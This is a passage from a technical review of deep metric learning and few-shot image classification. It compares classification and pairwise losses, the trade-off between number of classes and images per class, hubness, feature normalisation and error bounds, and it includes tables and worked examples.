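| Horiguchi and colleagues, GoogLeNet | +2.9 | +11.3 | −4.5 |
| Zhai and Wu, GoogLeNet | +0.6 | +3.8 | −1.9 |
| Zhai and Wu, BN-Inception | +2.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Zhai and Wu, ResNet-50 | −7.1 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Musgrave and colleagues, BN-Inception | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 |

*Lead of the best classification loss over the best pairwise or triplet loss in Recall@1, in percentage points. Triplet losses compare an image with one from its own class and one from another. The ResNet-50 row uses 128 features on both sides.*

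In the first three rows, the classifier does worst on products, as Horiguchi and colleagues' explanation predicts, though its deficit shrinks. In the last two rows, it does best on products and worst on birds, which have eleven times as many images per class. The Musgrave row deserves the most weight because it is the only one in which the same people tested both kinds of loss under the same conditions, and it also shows the smallest differences. The number of images per class therefore doesn't reliably determine which kind of loss does better, and the choice of network can reverse the result.

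Zhai and Wu, and Musgrave and colleagues, used classification losses with normalised features, whereas Horiguchi and colleagues used the plain loss. Boudiaf and colleagues also used the plain loss, training a ResNet-50 with an ordinary classification layer, dropout and label smoothing. They reached a Recall@1 on products of 81.1% with cosine distance and 80.8% with Euclidean distance, compared with Zhai and Wu's best result of 79.5%. On birds they reached 69.2% and 67.6% respectively. A plain classifier can therefore do well with five images per class, given a modern network and careful tuning, although the scores they compared against came from other papers and often from weaker networks.

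Newer work partly restores the original pattern. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, with the 12 best of 34 losses. When they randomly replaced some training labels, classification losses did best on iNaturalist 2018, a species dataset averaging 57 images per class, and contrastive losses did best on a product dataset. These results come from a transformer, and the two datasets differ in much besides images per class. Berton and colleagues also found that contrastive losses overtake classification losses at batches of about 256 to 512 images. Studies by Horiguchi, Zhai and Boudiaf and their colleagues used batches of 75 to 128 images, and Musgrave and colleagues used 32, all sizes that favour classification losses.

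### More classes or more images of each

In *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020) tested whether a fixed number of training images is better divided into a few large classes or many small ones. They drew 38,400 images at random from 6,000 ImageNet classes, varied how many classes the images came from, and trained a network with cosine softmax from scratch on each set. They then used each network to classify images from new classes by nearest centroid under cosine similarity, with five labelled examples per new class.

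Accuracy on miniImageNet's test classes peaked at around 384 training classes with 100 images each, about five points higher than with the usual 64 classes of 600 images. It fell again with very few images per class. When the test classes were bird species, accuracy was highest with more training classes and very few images in each. More images per class therefore helped only up to a point, beyond which labelling the same number of images from new classes improved accuracy more.

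In their experiments, Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks did best with as few as 30 images per class, compared with about 100 for the classifier, which fits the idea that a classifier needs more images of each class than metric learning does. The classifier also gained more from a much larger dataset. Trained on 64 random classes of 600 images each, it scored 75.5% on miniImageNet's test classes and Prototypical Networks scored 70.3%. Trained on all 6,000 classes, with about 7.1 million images, they scored 96.9% and 85.1%. Pretraining does not confound this comparison, but the larger dataset has far more classes as well as more images in each.

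A training set with more classes contains more varied images and also gives the network finer labels to learn. To separate the two effects, Sbai and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed only the labels, either by repeatedly splitting each class in half or by merging similar classes. Splitting improved accuracy on new classes when they started from 96 classes, and merging improved it when they started from 1,536. At 384, both reduced it. The number of labels therefore matters even when the images stay the same. However, they split the classes using features from a network trained on the full 6,000 classes, and splitting didn't help when they used self-supervised features.

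Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, ran a similar experiment, pre-training a ResNet-18 on 1,000 to 100,000 ImageNet images. They tested the frozen features with linear probes on six other datasets, so their results don't directly concern distances between features. With the number of classes fixed, more images per class lowered the error, which is evidence against the worry that extra images only fit the network more tightly to its training classes. With the total number of images fixed, an intermediate number of classes gave the lowest error. On dog breeds, for example, pre-training on 50,000 images gave an error of 65.0% with 1,000 classes and 59.1% with 200.

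They explain the middle course with an upper bound on the error on the new task. For n images in each of K classes, and N = nK images in total, the bound is

A/√n + B/√K + C/√N + D

where A, B, C and D depend on the data but not on n, K or N. Adding classes to a fixed total lowers the second term and raises the first. The bound is smallest at K = (B/A)√N, so the best number of classes and the best number of images per class should both grow with the square root of the total. If 200 classes of 250 images are best for 50,000 images, then 400 classes of 500 should be best for 200,000. A bound doesn't have to track the error it limits, but the measured curves for different totals did line up as it predicts. Accuracy also changed little near the best split, so a rough choice is good enough.

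Recent studies agree that the number of training classes matters. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained to label an image from a few examples in their input gained more from extra classes than from extra images per class. Berton and colleagues found that removing training classes hurt performance by a similar amount with all 12 losses they tested, which goes against the idea that one kind of loss depends more than another on the amount of training data. Neither study held the total number of images fixed, since removing classes also removed their images. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that extra training classes helped only when they were related to the new classes.

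### An experiment that would settle the matter

No experiment has both compared a classifier with metric learning and fixed the total number of images while varying the number per class. Horiguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches but let the total vary, while Sbai and colleagues fixed the total but reported mainly where each method did best. A decisive test would train the same convolutional network from random weights on 32,000 images, divided into 100 classes of 320, 400 classes of 80, 1,600 classes of 20 and 6,400 classes of 5. At each split it would compare a plain classifier, a normalised classifier and a good pairwise loss. Each method would need tuning separately on validation classes kept apart from the training classes, at small and large batch sizes, and enough training steps for the weight vectors of 6,400 classes to settle. The test would measure Recall@1 on one fixed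 set of new classes, with the same number of test images in each.

Repeating the runs with 8,000 and 128,000 images would then distinguish between the explanations. If Horiguchi and colleagues are right, the pairwise loss should overtake the classifier at about the same number of images per class whatever the total number of images. If the crossover came at a fixed number of classes, the likely cause would be the classification layer, which has more weight vectors to train when there are more classes. If the classifier's lead grew with the total and hardly changed with how the images were divided into classes, the 2017 experiment would have measured the effect of a small dataset. Final runs starting from ImageNet weights would show how much of any difference pretraining hides.

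## Effect of the number of labelled examples per new class and of the distance used

On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, Wang and colleagues' 121-layer network scored 57.8% with one labelled example per new class and 80.4% with five, using Euclidean distance on unprocessed features. Both tests use the same frozen features, so the gap of almost 23 points comes entirely from the classification step. Simple arithmetic on the features closes part of it.

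### Why a spread-out class loses with few examples

The nearest-centroid rule would ideally use the true mean feature vector of each new class, but it has only the mean of m labelled examples. Here d² is the squared distance between the true means of classes i and j, and v_i and v_j are the total variances of the two classes. A class's total variance is the average squared distance of its images' feature vectors from their true mean.

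The average of m images misses the true mean of class i by v_i/m in squared distance, on average. A new image of class i lies at an average squared distance of v_i from the same mean. The two deviations are independent, so they add up:

average squared distance to the centroid of class i = v_i + v_i/m

average squared distance to the centroid of class j = d² + v_i + v_j/m

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the expected margin, which is positive when images of class i are on average closer to their own centroid:

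expected margin = d² + (v_j − v_i)/m

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) bases its error bounds on this margin. Suppose d² is 4, class i is spread out (v_i = 10) and class j is compact (v_j = 2).

| Labelled examples per class | To the centroid of class i | To the centroid of class j | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
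| 1 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 5 | 12 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 3.6 |

*Average squared distances for a new image of class i.*

With one example per class, images of class i are on average closer to the wrong example, even though the features separate the two class means. Images of class j are favoured, with an expected margin of 12 with one example, 5.6 with five and 4.4 with twenty. With few examples, the rule is therefore biased towards compact classes. This bias is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of examples per class, so most of it is gone by five examples.

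### Noise when the classes are equally spread

If v_i equals v_j, the expected margin is d² for any number of examples. Accuracy is still lower with few examples, because the margin then varies more between images and between random draws of the examples. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) derives a lower bound on the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule in this case, assuming that the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. In this bound, the spread within classes is always multiplied by (1 + 1/m). The multiplier is 2 with one example, 1.2 with five, 1.1 with ten and 1.05 with twenty, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few examples.

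A four-layer Prototypical Network reached 48.9% accuracy on miniImageNet with one labelled example per new class, 64.7% with five and 68.9% with ten.

An example shows where the noise comes from. Suppose that both classes have 100 normally distributed features, each with a variance σ² of 0.1, and that d² is again 4. With D features, the variance of the margin is

4d²σ²(1 + 1/m) + 8Dσ⁴/m + 4Dσ⁴/m²

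With one example per class, the variance is 15.2, so the standard deviation is 3.9, about as large as the margin of 4, and the rule labels about 85% of images correctly. With five examples, the standard deviation is 1.9 and accuracy is about 98%. With exact class means, accuracy would be 99.9%.

The last two terms of the formula grow with the number of features and account for 12 of the 15.2. They come from errors in the estimated class means along directions that don't separate the classes. With one example per class, every feature that varies without helping to tell the classes apart therefore makes classification less accurate. Real features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the figures are only an illustration.

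Cao and colleagues found evidence of this effect by keeping only the 60 directions in which the training-class features of a Prototypical Network varied most. One-shot accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 44.8% to 49.4%, and five-shot accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68.6%. Choosing directions with high variation between training classes relative to the variation within them gave 50.2% and 68.3%. Discarding most of the directions helped more with one example than with five, as expected from the formula.

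The network in that experiment had trained on episodes with five labelled examples per class. This number, which is separate from the number of images per training class, also affects accuracy. A network trained on ten-example episodes scored 40.0% on one-shot tasks, nine points below a network trained on one-example episodes, but on ten-shot tasks it scored higher, with 72.5% against 68.9%. With ten examples in each episode, the centroids are accurate even when the classes are spread out, so the loss penalises that spread less. Cao and colleagues confirmed that the variance between classes, relative to the variance within them, fell as the number of examples per episode rose. Whether an ordinary classifier or a Prototypical Network scores higher can therefore depend on whether the episodes match the test.

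### Examples that attract too many images

The bias towards compact classes is a case of a more general problem with nearest neighbours in high-dimensional spaces. A few points, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the other points. If a labelled example is a hub, it will be a nearest neighbour of many test images, whatever their class.

Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, give a short proof of why hubs arise, building on earlier work by Radovanović and colleagues. Let x be a random test point from a distribution centred on zero, and let y be a fixed labelled point. The average squared distance between them is

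E‖x − y‖² = E‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

because the cross term −2x·y averages to zero. The first part is the same for every labelled point, so the point nearest the centre is on average the closest to everything. If the test points have an average squared length of 20, a labelled point with squared length 1 lies at an average squared distance of 21, and one with squared length 9 at 29. Shigeto and colleagues also show that the gap between two such points widens with the variance of the labelled points. They were studying translation and image tagging by matching vectors, but the proof doesn't depend on what the points represent.

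In the earlier example, a labelled image from the compact class usually lies close to its class mean. One from the spread-out class usually lies far from its class mean, and therefore far from most images of either class, so the compact class's image becomes the hub.

A hub, meaning a point that is the nearest neighbour of many images, does little harm if most of those images belong to its own class. But with only one example per class, a hub can be the nearest neighbour of most of a task's test images, and so mislabel those from other classes. Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning*, found this problem in many few-shot methods, where one class's average was the nearest neighbour of many test images regardless of their class. Their remedy is to rescale each feature vector so that its components have a mean of zero and a standard deviation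 of one.

### Normalising and centring the features

L2 normalisation removes one source of hubs, because no labelled example can then be closer to the centre than another merely by being shorter or longer. It leaves another source in place. Averaged over all the test images, the squared distance 2 − 2x·y between vectors of length 1 becomes

2 − 2x̄·y

where x̄ is the average test vector. The labelled example that points most nearly in the direction of x̄ is then the closest to a typical test image. In most convolutional networks the last step before the features turns negative values into zeros, so all the vectors lean the same way and x̄ is far from zero. Suppose x̄ has length 0.8, and two labelled examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with it. Their average squared distances to the test images are 0.56 and 0.88, a large head start for the first example.

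Centring the features on the training images' average before normalising removes their shared direction. If the new classes have a similar average to the training classes, their centred features then average close to zero, and no example is closer to queries merely because it lies near the shared direction. Centring after normalising does not help, because it leaves all the distances unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ordinary classifiers of several designs. All the scores below use Euclidean distance and 5-way miniImageNet tasks.

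| Network | Labelled examples per new class | Raw features | Normalised | Centred, then normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1 | 33.2% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| 4 layers | 5 | 63.3% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 1 | 56.1% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 5 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 1 | 57.3% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 5 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.3% |
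| DenseNet, 121 layers | 1 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 5 | 80.4% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

With one example per class, the two steps together added 16.5 points for the small network and about six or seven for the large ones. With five examples, they added 3.7 points for the small network and about one for the large ones. Averaging five vectors into a centroid cancels much of what makes a single example unusual. An early paper that reported a one-shot score on raw features could therefore have made an ordinary classifier look far worse than it was.

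Centring is the less reliable of the two steps. It raised every one-shot score on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, but with five examples it slightly lowered the score in six of the twelve combinations of network and dataset. Wang and colleagues also scored the DenseNet after each of its 90 passes through the training data, and centring consistently improved its one-shot score.

They also trained the four-layer network with the Prototypical Networks loss. Centring and normalising its features raised one-shot accuracy only from 49.6% to 50.1%, and five-shot accuracy from 67.8% to 68.5%. On raw features, training the distance gave 16 points more accuracy than training an ordinary classifier in the one-shot test. After both steps, the advantage was less than one point with one example and under two points with five. For a network of this size, centring and normalising therefore achieve most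 of the one-shot gain from distance training, without retraining.

The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and the more the vectors differ, the shorter it is. For example, two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity therefore agree when there is one normalised example per class but can disagree when there are five. Suppose a test image of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with a class average of length 0.3 and a cosine of 0.75 with another of length 0.95. The first class is closer by cosine similarity, but the second, tighter class is closer by squared Euclidean distance (0.48 against 0.61). Rescaling each average to length 1, as in weight imprinting, restores the agreement.

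### How closely hubs and accuracy move together

Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, measured hubness by counting, for each image in a task, how many other images had it among their nearest neighbours, then computing the skewness of those counts. Skewness is zero when the counts are spread symmetrically and high when a few images are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. They also proved that points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have no hubs, and designed a method, noHub, that moves the features towards an even spread while trying to keep neighbouring images together.

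| Network | Processing | Skewness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | None | 1.35 | 55.7% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | Normalised | 0.94 | 68.2% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | Centred, then normalised | 0.67 | 69.6% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | noHub | 0.32 | 72.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | None | 1.60 | 63.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Normalised | 0.78 | 74.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Centred, then normalised | 0.98 | 71.3% |
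| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | noHub | 0.29 | 78.2% |

*One-shot miniImageNet tasks, averaged over six few-shot classifiers.*

Within each network, lower skewness went with higher accuracy in every row. Centring the Wide ResNet's features raised their skewness and lowered accuracy by three points, whereas Wang and colleagues had gained 2.3 points by centring the features of a network of the same design. Trosten and colleagues used published weights from earlier work, so the two networks were trained differently. The results plausibly conflict because the average of the training classes was a poor estimate of the average of the new ones. Centring does not help every network, so its effect should be checked for each one.

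Most of the six classifiers behind the table's accuracies are transductive, meaning that they use all of a task's test images together before labelling any of them, which an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule doesn't do. noHub also uses the test images together. At least one of the classifiers depends so heavily on vector length that it scored exactly 20%, or chance, on the ResNet's raw features, which lowers the average in the ResNet's first row.

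Trosten and colleagues point out that more labelled examples reduce the damage from hubs, but the hubs themselves don't seem to go away. In five-shot tasks, the skewness of the ResNet's raw features was 1.44, slightly higher than in one-shot tasks. Probably the same images remain hubs, but averaging five examples dilutes the influence of any one of them.

Spreading points perfectly evenly would destroy the clusters that make classification possible. Trosten and colleagues varied how noHub balances an even spread against preserving neighbours. Accuracy was highest with heavy emphasis on the even spread and dropped sharply once the emphasis on preserving neighbours passed a certain level. This is consistent with the view that hubs reduce one-shot accuracy on these features at least as much as a lack of class structure does.

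### Features with the wrong weight

Normalising multiplies all the features of an image by the same number, and centring shifts each feature by a constant. Neither step changes how much one feature counts relative to another. A feature with a wide range still counts for more in a Euclidean distance than one with a narrow range, as in the earlier two-feature example. The network's training sets these ranges, and they suit the training classes.

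Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, worked out what the ranges should have been. They considered two new classes and asked how to rescale each feature so as to minimise an upper bound on the nearest-centroid error, assuming that the features are uncorrelated. The best weight for a feature is proportional to

|difference between the two class means| / (sum of the two class variances)

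One example uses photographs of two apple diseases and a network trained on miniImageNet. For one feature, the class means differ by about 0.03 and the variances are 0.13 and 0.11, which gives a weight of 0.125. For another, the means differ by 0.13 and the variances are 0.03 and 0.08, which gives a weight of 1.18. The second feature should count more than nine times as much as the first, but the first has more influence on an unweighted distance because it varies more.

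These weights require the means and variances of the new classes, which a few examples can't supply. Luo and colleagues calculated them from the whole test dataset to see how much accuracy was at stake. They also tried a fixed function that needs no information about the new classes. It replaces each feature value λ by

1 / (ln(1/λ + 1))^1.3

which compresses large values and raises small ones. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.61 and a value of 0.01 becomes 0.14, so a ratio of 30 falls to about 4.4.

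| Rule and features | Unchanged | Fixed function | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid on Prototypical Network features | 80.7% | 83.1% | 87.7% |
| Linear classifier on features from S2M2, a variant of ordinary classifier training | 86.0% | 87.8% | 91.7% |

*Two-class tasks with five labelled examples per class, averaged over ten datasets.*

The two rows use different networks, so they can't be used to compare the two rules. Within each row, the ideal weights removed more than a third of the errors. These weights rely on statistics that include the test images, so the last column is an upper bound, not an achievable score. Still, the gains show that the features contained more information about the new classes than a plain distance could use. The linear classifier gained 5.7 points with the ideal weights, so five examples per class weren't enough for a trained rule to find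 the right weights either.

Luo and colleagues also applied the fixed function to 11 networks and 19 datasets in 5-way 5-shot tasks. The average gain ranged from 0.5 points on chest X-rays to 7.5 on Omniglot. The function requires non-negative features, so it can't be applied after centring.

### Bounds on the error

Luthra and colleagues derived upper bounds on the error of the nearest-centroid rule from two ratios. The class-distance-normalised variance divides the total spread of two classes by the squared distance between their means:

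V = (v_i + v_j) / d²

The directional version counts only how much class i varies along the straight line through the two means:

Ṽ = (variance of class i along that line) / d²

In the example with d² = 4, v_i = 10 and v_j = 2, V is 3. If class i's variance is spread evenly over 100 features, its variance along the line is only 0.1, and Ṽ is 0.025.

If the rule had the exact class means, V would not matter. An image of class i would be mislabelled only if its features differed from the class mean, along the line between the two means, by more than half the distance d between them. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance along the line divided by (d/2)², which equals 4Ṽ, or 10% in the example. For normally distributed features the true error would be under 0.1%, far below this bound. However, Luthra and colleagues prove that no factor smaller than 4 would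 hold for every distribution with the same variance.

With m examples per class, where m is at least 10, their bound for a pair of classes is

error ≤ (4Ṽ + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²) / (1 + (v_j − v_i)/(m d²))²

with

E₁ = 4(V² + V/4)/m

E₂ = V/m

E₃ = (Θ + 2(m − 1)V²)/m³

Here Θ, which measures outliers, is the average fourth power of an image's distance from its class mean, summed over both classes and divided by d⁴. For more than two classes, Luthra and colleagues sum the bound over all the wrong classes for each correct class, then average over the correct classes.

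Adding examples does not change the 4Ṽ term. E₁ and E₂ shrink in proportion to 1/m. In E₃, the part with V² shrinks roughly as 1/m² and the part with outliers as 1/m³. The denominator is the square of the expected margin divided by d², and it approaches 1. A class that is very spread out overall can therefore still be easy to recognise with enough examples, as long as it varies little along the line towards each other class. Its overall spread determines how many examples the rule needs.

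In the example, the bound on the error for class i falls slowly as examples are added. It is 0.84 with 100 examples, higher than the error rate from guessing between two classes, and about 0.17 with 1,000. It doesn't apply with one example, because the proof assumes a positive expected margin. The older kind of bound, which grows with V instead of Ṽ, would be useless here for any number of examples.

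The bound did better on real networks. Luthra and colleagues tested it on published self-supervised networks, using randomly drawn pairs of miniImageNet classes, and compared it with the measured nearest-centroid error at each number of examples. They report that the bound follows the error closely and falls below 50% at moderate numbers of examples, where their group's previous bound stayed above 50%. However, a bound below 50% on a two-class task only guarantees an error lower than random guessing, and they averaged over only five random repetitions.

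In a separate experiment, they trained four kinds of self-supervised network from scratch on miniImageNet. During training, the directional ratio fell from 0.5–2 to about 1/32–1/8, while V decreased only modestly. At the final ratios, the 4Ṽ term alone is 12.5–50%, so the bounds are better at explaining how accuracy depends on m than at predicting the accuracy itself. Some of the networks were transformers, and none was an ordinary classifier. For ordinary classifiers, neural collapse would shrink both ratios on the training classes, but the new classes can stay much less tightly clustered.

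### How the rules diverge as examples accumulate

The 1-NN and nearest-centroid rules are identical with one example per class but diverge as m grows. Averaging cancels the examples' deviations, so the centroid rule loses its bias towards compact classes. The 1-NN rule does no averaging, so for a new image of class i and any pair of labelled examples, one from class i and one from class j, the expected margin stays at d² + v_j − v_i, or −4 in the example, however many examples there are. Extra examples help only by raising the chance that one of them lies unusually close to the image.

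That chance rises slowly in a space with many dimensions. Suppose again that each class's variance is spread evenly over 100 normally distributed features. With 100 labelled examples per class, a typical new image of class i lies at a squared distance of about 14.3 from the nearest example of class i and about 13.4 from the nearest example of class j. The 1-NN rule would still misclassify this image, while the centroid rule would have an expected margin of 3.9.

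The centroid rule can do worse than the 1-NN rule when a class forms several separate clusters. The centroid then lies between the clusters, possibly far from any image, and more examples don't help because the estimate settles on that same position. The 1-NN rule can follow any shape given enough examples. By a standard result in statistics, its error with unlimited examples is at most twice the lowest error that any rule could reach on the same features. The centroid rule has no such guarantee because it always draws a flat boundary between two classes. This may be why tests with hundreds of labelled images per class tend to use a vote among neighbours, while few-shot tests tend to use centroids.

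Ben Abdallah (2016) tested the 1-NN rule with 1 to 20 labelled examples per class in a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Convolutional Neural Networks as Feature Extractors for Data-Scarce Visual Searches*. The small test used an ImageNet network to classify cropped images of 19 kinds of logo. Accuracy rose with almost every added example and reached 90% at 17 examples per class. Cosine similarity did slightly better than Euclidean distance. The layer below the last hidden layer did better than the last hidden layer, as in other early transfer studies.

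Using one neighbour also worked better than a vote among three or five, but the thesis's voting rule gives no label unless one class has a majority. With one example per class, three neighbours always come from three different classes, so the three-neighbour rule could never give a correct answer.

The thesis is inconsistent about which network it used. It names the pretrained model as GoogLeNet but describes five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, which doesn't match GoogLeNet. Its conclusion also calls the sixth layer convolutional, though by that description it is fully connected. It is therefore unclear which network the result about layers applies to, but the rise in accuracy with more examples doesn't depend on which network was used.

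The number of labelled examples affects trained linear classifiers differently. They can learn how much weight to give each feature, but only if the examples are sufficient to estimate how much that feature varies within a class, which is impossible with a single example. This fits the earlier results of Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose trained layer beat the nearest neighbour with five examples but not with one.

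Luo and colleagues extended the comparison to 400 labelled images per class on miniImageNet's test classes, using a network trained with S2M2. They measured how much their fixed function improved each rule, as a sign of how badly the rule weighted the features. For the nearest-centroid rule, the gain stayed about the same as the number of examples grew. A centroid estimated from 400 images is very accurate, but the distance to it still uses the feature weights left by the training classes. The gain for the linear classifier shrank because it found more suitable weights itself when given more examples.

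Retraining the whole network on the labelled images did worse than the other methods with few examples and better with many. The fixed function no longer improved the results, since retraining can change the features directly. With hundreds of labelled images per class, a frozen network with a nearest-centroid rule can therefore do much worse than the same network after retraining, and adding more examples won't remove the difference.

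## Effect of how similar the new classes are to the training classes

Vinyals and colleagues found that accuracy was only five points lower than on the training classes when the new classes were 118 chosen at random from ImageNet. It was 30 points lower when the new classes were ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. Both tests used the same network design, cosine matching and one labelled example per class, so the choice of new classes can matter more than centring or normalising the features.

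### ImageNet without its dogs

For each test, they trained an Inception network, a convolutional design, on the other 882 classes, then froze it and matched images on its last-layer features in 5-way 1-shot tasks. They also used each network as the starting point for a Matching Network, which trains on small tasks that imitate the test.

| Method | Random split: training classes | Random split: new classes | Dog split: training classes | Dog split: new classes |
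|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 42.8% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| Frozen Inception features | 92.6% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 59.8% |
| Matching Networks | 97.0% | 93.2% | 96.4% | 58.8% |
| Inception trained on all 1,000 classes | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% |

*The last row uses that network's own classification layer, restricted to the five classes in the task.*

On the random classes, Matching Networks cut the error rate from 12.4% to 6.8%. Vinyals and colleagues saw in the mistakes that nearest-neighbour classification on the frozen features sometimes picked one labelled picture over all the others, usually a cluttered one or one of nearly constant colour. Such a picture is a hub, as described in the previous section. Matching Networks often avoided the problem, probably because in this more elaborate version the labelled examples affect one another's features.

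The extra training did not help on the dog classes. Vinyals and colleagues suspect the cause was their choice of training tasks. They drew the classes for each training task at random, so a typical one might contain a teapot, a lizard and a truck, while a dog task contains five breeds. They suggest drawing training tasks from groups of similar classes instead, but did not try it. If they are right, Matching Networks had learned a distance suited to coarse distinctions rather than a general measure of similarity.

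### Two causes of the 30-point drop

When all 118 dog breeds are left out of training, the network has seen no close relatives of them. When 118 of the 1,000 classes are left out at random instead, about 104 of the breeds stay in the training set on average, so a left-out breed still has many close relatives there.

The dog tasks are also harder in themselves. All five classes in a dog task are breeds, which would be hard to tell apart from one photograph of each even if the network had trained on dogs. If a task draws five classes at random from all of ImageNet, only about one task in nine contains two or more breeds of dog. The 90.0% on the training classes comes from mixed tasks, so the fall from 90.0% to 59.8% reflects both the new classes and the harder tasks.

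The rows for raw pixels and for the network trained on all classes don't separate the two effects. Pixels work about equally well on dogs and other classes, but they mostly reflect colour and layout. The network trained on all 1,000 classes scores about 99% on dogs, which shows that the photographs contain enough information to tell the breeds apart. But that network learned from many photographs of every breed, while the nearest-neighbour rule had one example.

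Cosine matching on the same network's frozen features would have been a useful control. If it had scored 85% on dog tasks, the similarity of the breeds would explain about five of the 30 points, and their absence from training the other 25. If it had scored 65%, the split would be reversed.

A better design would test every network on the same 59 breeds and vary only the training set. The first network would train on those 59 breeds and other classes, the second on the remaining 59 breeds and other classes, and the third on no dogs. All three training sets would have the same number of classes and images. The difference in accuracy between the first and second networks would measure the effect of the test breeds being new, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of having no similar classes in training.

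### A theory of which new classes benefit

Yoo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why nearest-neighbour classification should work better when the new classes are similar to the training classes. They analyse a network with one hidden layer that takes images as input and starts with random weights, and examine how one training step on a squared-error loss changes its features.

1. For every pair of training classes i and j, define a direction β_ij = (sum of the images of class i − sum of the images of class j) / n, where n is the number of training images. With equally large classes, it points from the average image of class j to that of class i.
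2. In a large network, the training step adds almost nothing to the weights except a mixture of these directions. Hidden unit u goes from its random weights w_u to w_u + c Σ a_u,ij β_ij. Here c is a constant that depends on the activation function, and a_u,ij is the random weight that connects the unit to the output for that pair of classes.
3. The unit's output for a new image is therefore σ(w_u·x + c Σ a_u,ij (β_ij·x)), where σ is the activation function.

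Training therefore affects the features of a new image only through the numbers β_ij·x, which measure how far the image extends along each direction that separates two training classes. If all these numbers are zero, the image has the same features as it would in the untrained network.

Suppose the training classes are cars and birds, so there is one direction, β, which points from birds to cars. Suppose also that there are two hidden units with output weights 1 and −1, that c is 1, and that σ replaces negative values with zero. Ignoring the random part, a bus with β·x = 2 gets features (2, 0), a lorry with 2.2 gets (2.2, 0), and a bat with −2 gets (0, 2). The bus is 2.83 from the bat but only 0.2 from the lorry. Every kind of mushroom with β·x = 0 gets the same features, (0, 0).

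Yoo and colleagues call a new class "assigned" to a training class if it falls on that class's side of the boundary. Buses and lorries, for example, are both assigned to cars. They predict that greater similarity to the training data makes two new classes easier to separate if they are assigned to different training classes, and harder if they are assigned to the same one. A network trained without dogs would probably assign most breeds to a few remaining animals, such as wolves and foxes, so the theory would predict difficulty with the dog tasks.

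They also predict that greater similarity raises "cohesion", the average inner product between the features of two images of one class. This equals the squared length of the class's average feature vector. The prediction is of limited use because cohesion can grow without the images getting any closer together, and L2 normalisation removes it. On artificial data, Recall@1 followed the separation between classes. When two new classes shared an assignment, Recall@1 tended to fall as similarity increased, even though cohesion rose.

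The theory describes a two-layer network after one training step, which is much simpler than a fully trained ResNet. When Yoo and colleagues tested deeper networks, separation generally still grew with similarity but declined when similarity was highest. The theory is therefore most useful for generating predictions to test on real networks.

### Cars, birds, products and clothing

Their main test on real images used four datasets: cars, birds, Stanford Online Products and a set of clothing photographs. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the training classes of one dataset and measured Recall@1 on the new classes of all four. Some networks started from random weights and others from ImageNet weights.

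| Trained on | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 92.7 | 19.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 |
| Birds | 43.9 | 64.1 | 48.4 | 25.2 |
| Products | 49.9 | 28.7 | 63.8 | 36.6 |
| Clothing | 24.5 | 14.8 | 54.5 | 86.7 |

*Recall@1 on new classes, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. Averages of three runs.*

A second version of each training set included the related ImageNet classes, such as 40 kinds of vehicle for cars. Across two networks, two starting points, two versions of the training set and four test sets, training on the matching dataset scored highest in 29 of 32 comparisons. Two of the exceptions were on birds with a ResNet-50 trained from random weights, which scored below 10% with every training set. In the third, a ResNet-18 scored 49.2% on products after training on birds and 49.0% after training on products.

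The network trained on cars scored a surprisingly low 19.8% on birds. Musgrave and colleagues measured more than twice that for a GoogLeNet with ImageNet weights alone. The networks differ, but training on cars seems to have removed much of what the ImageNet weights encoded about birds. This supports the view that the last layer becomes fitted to its latest training classes.

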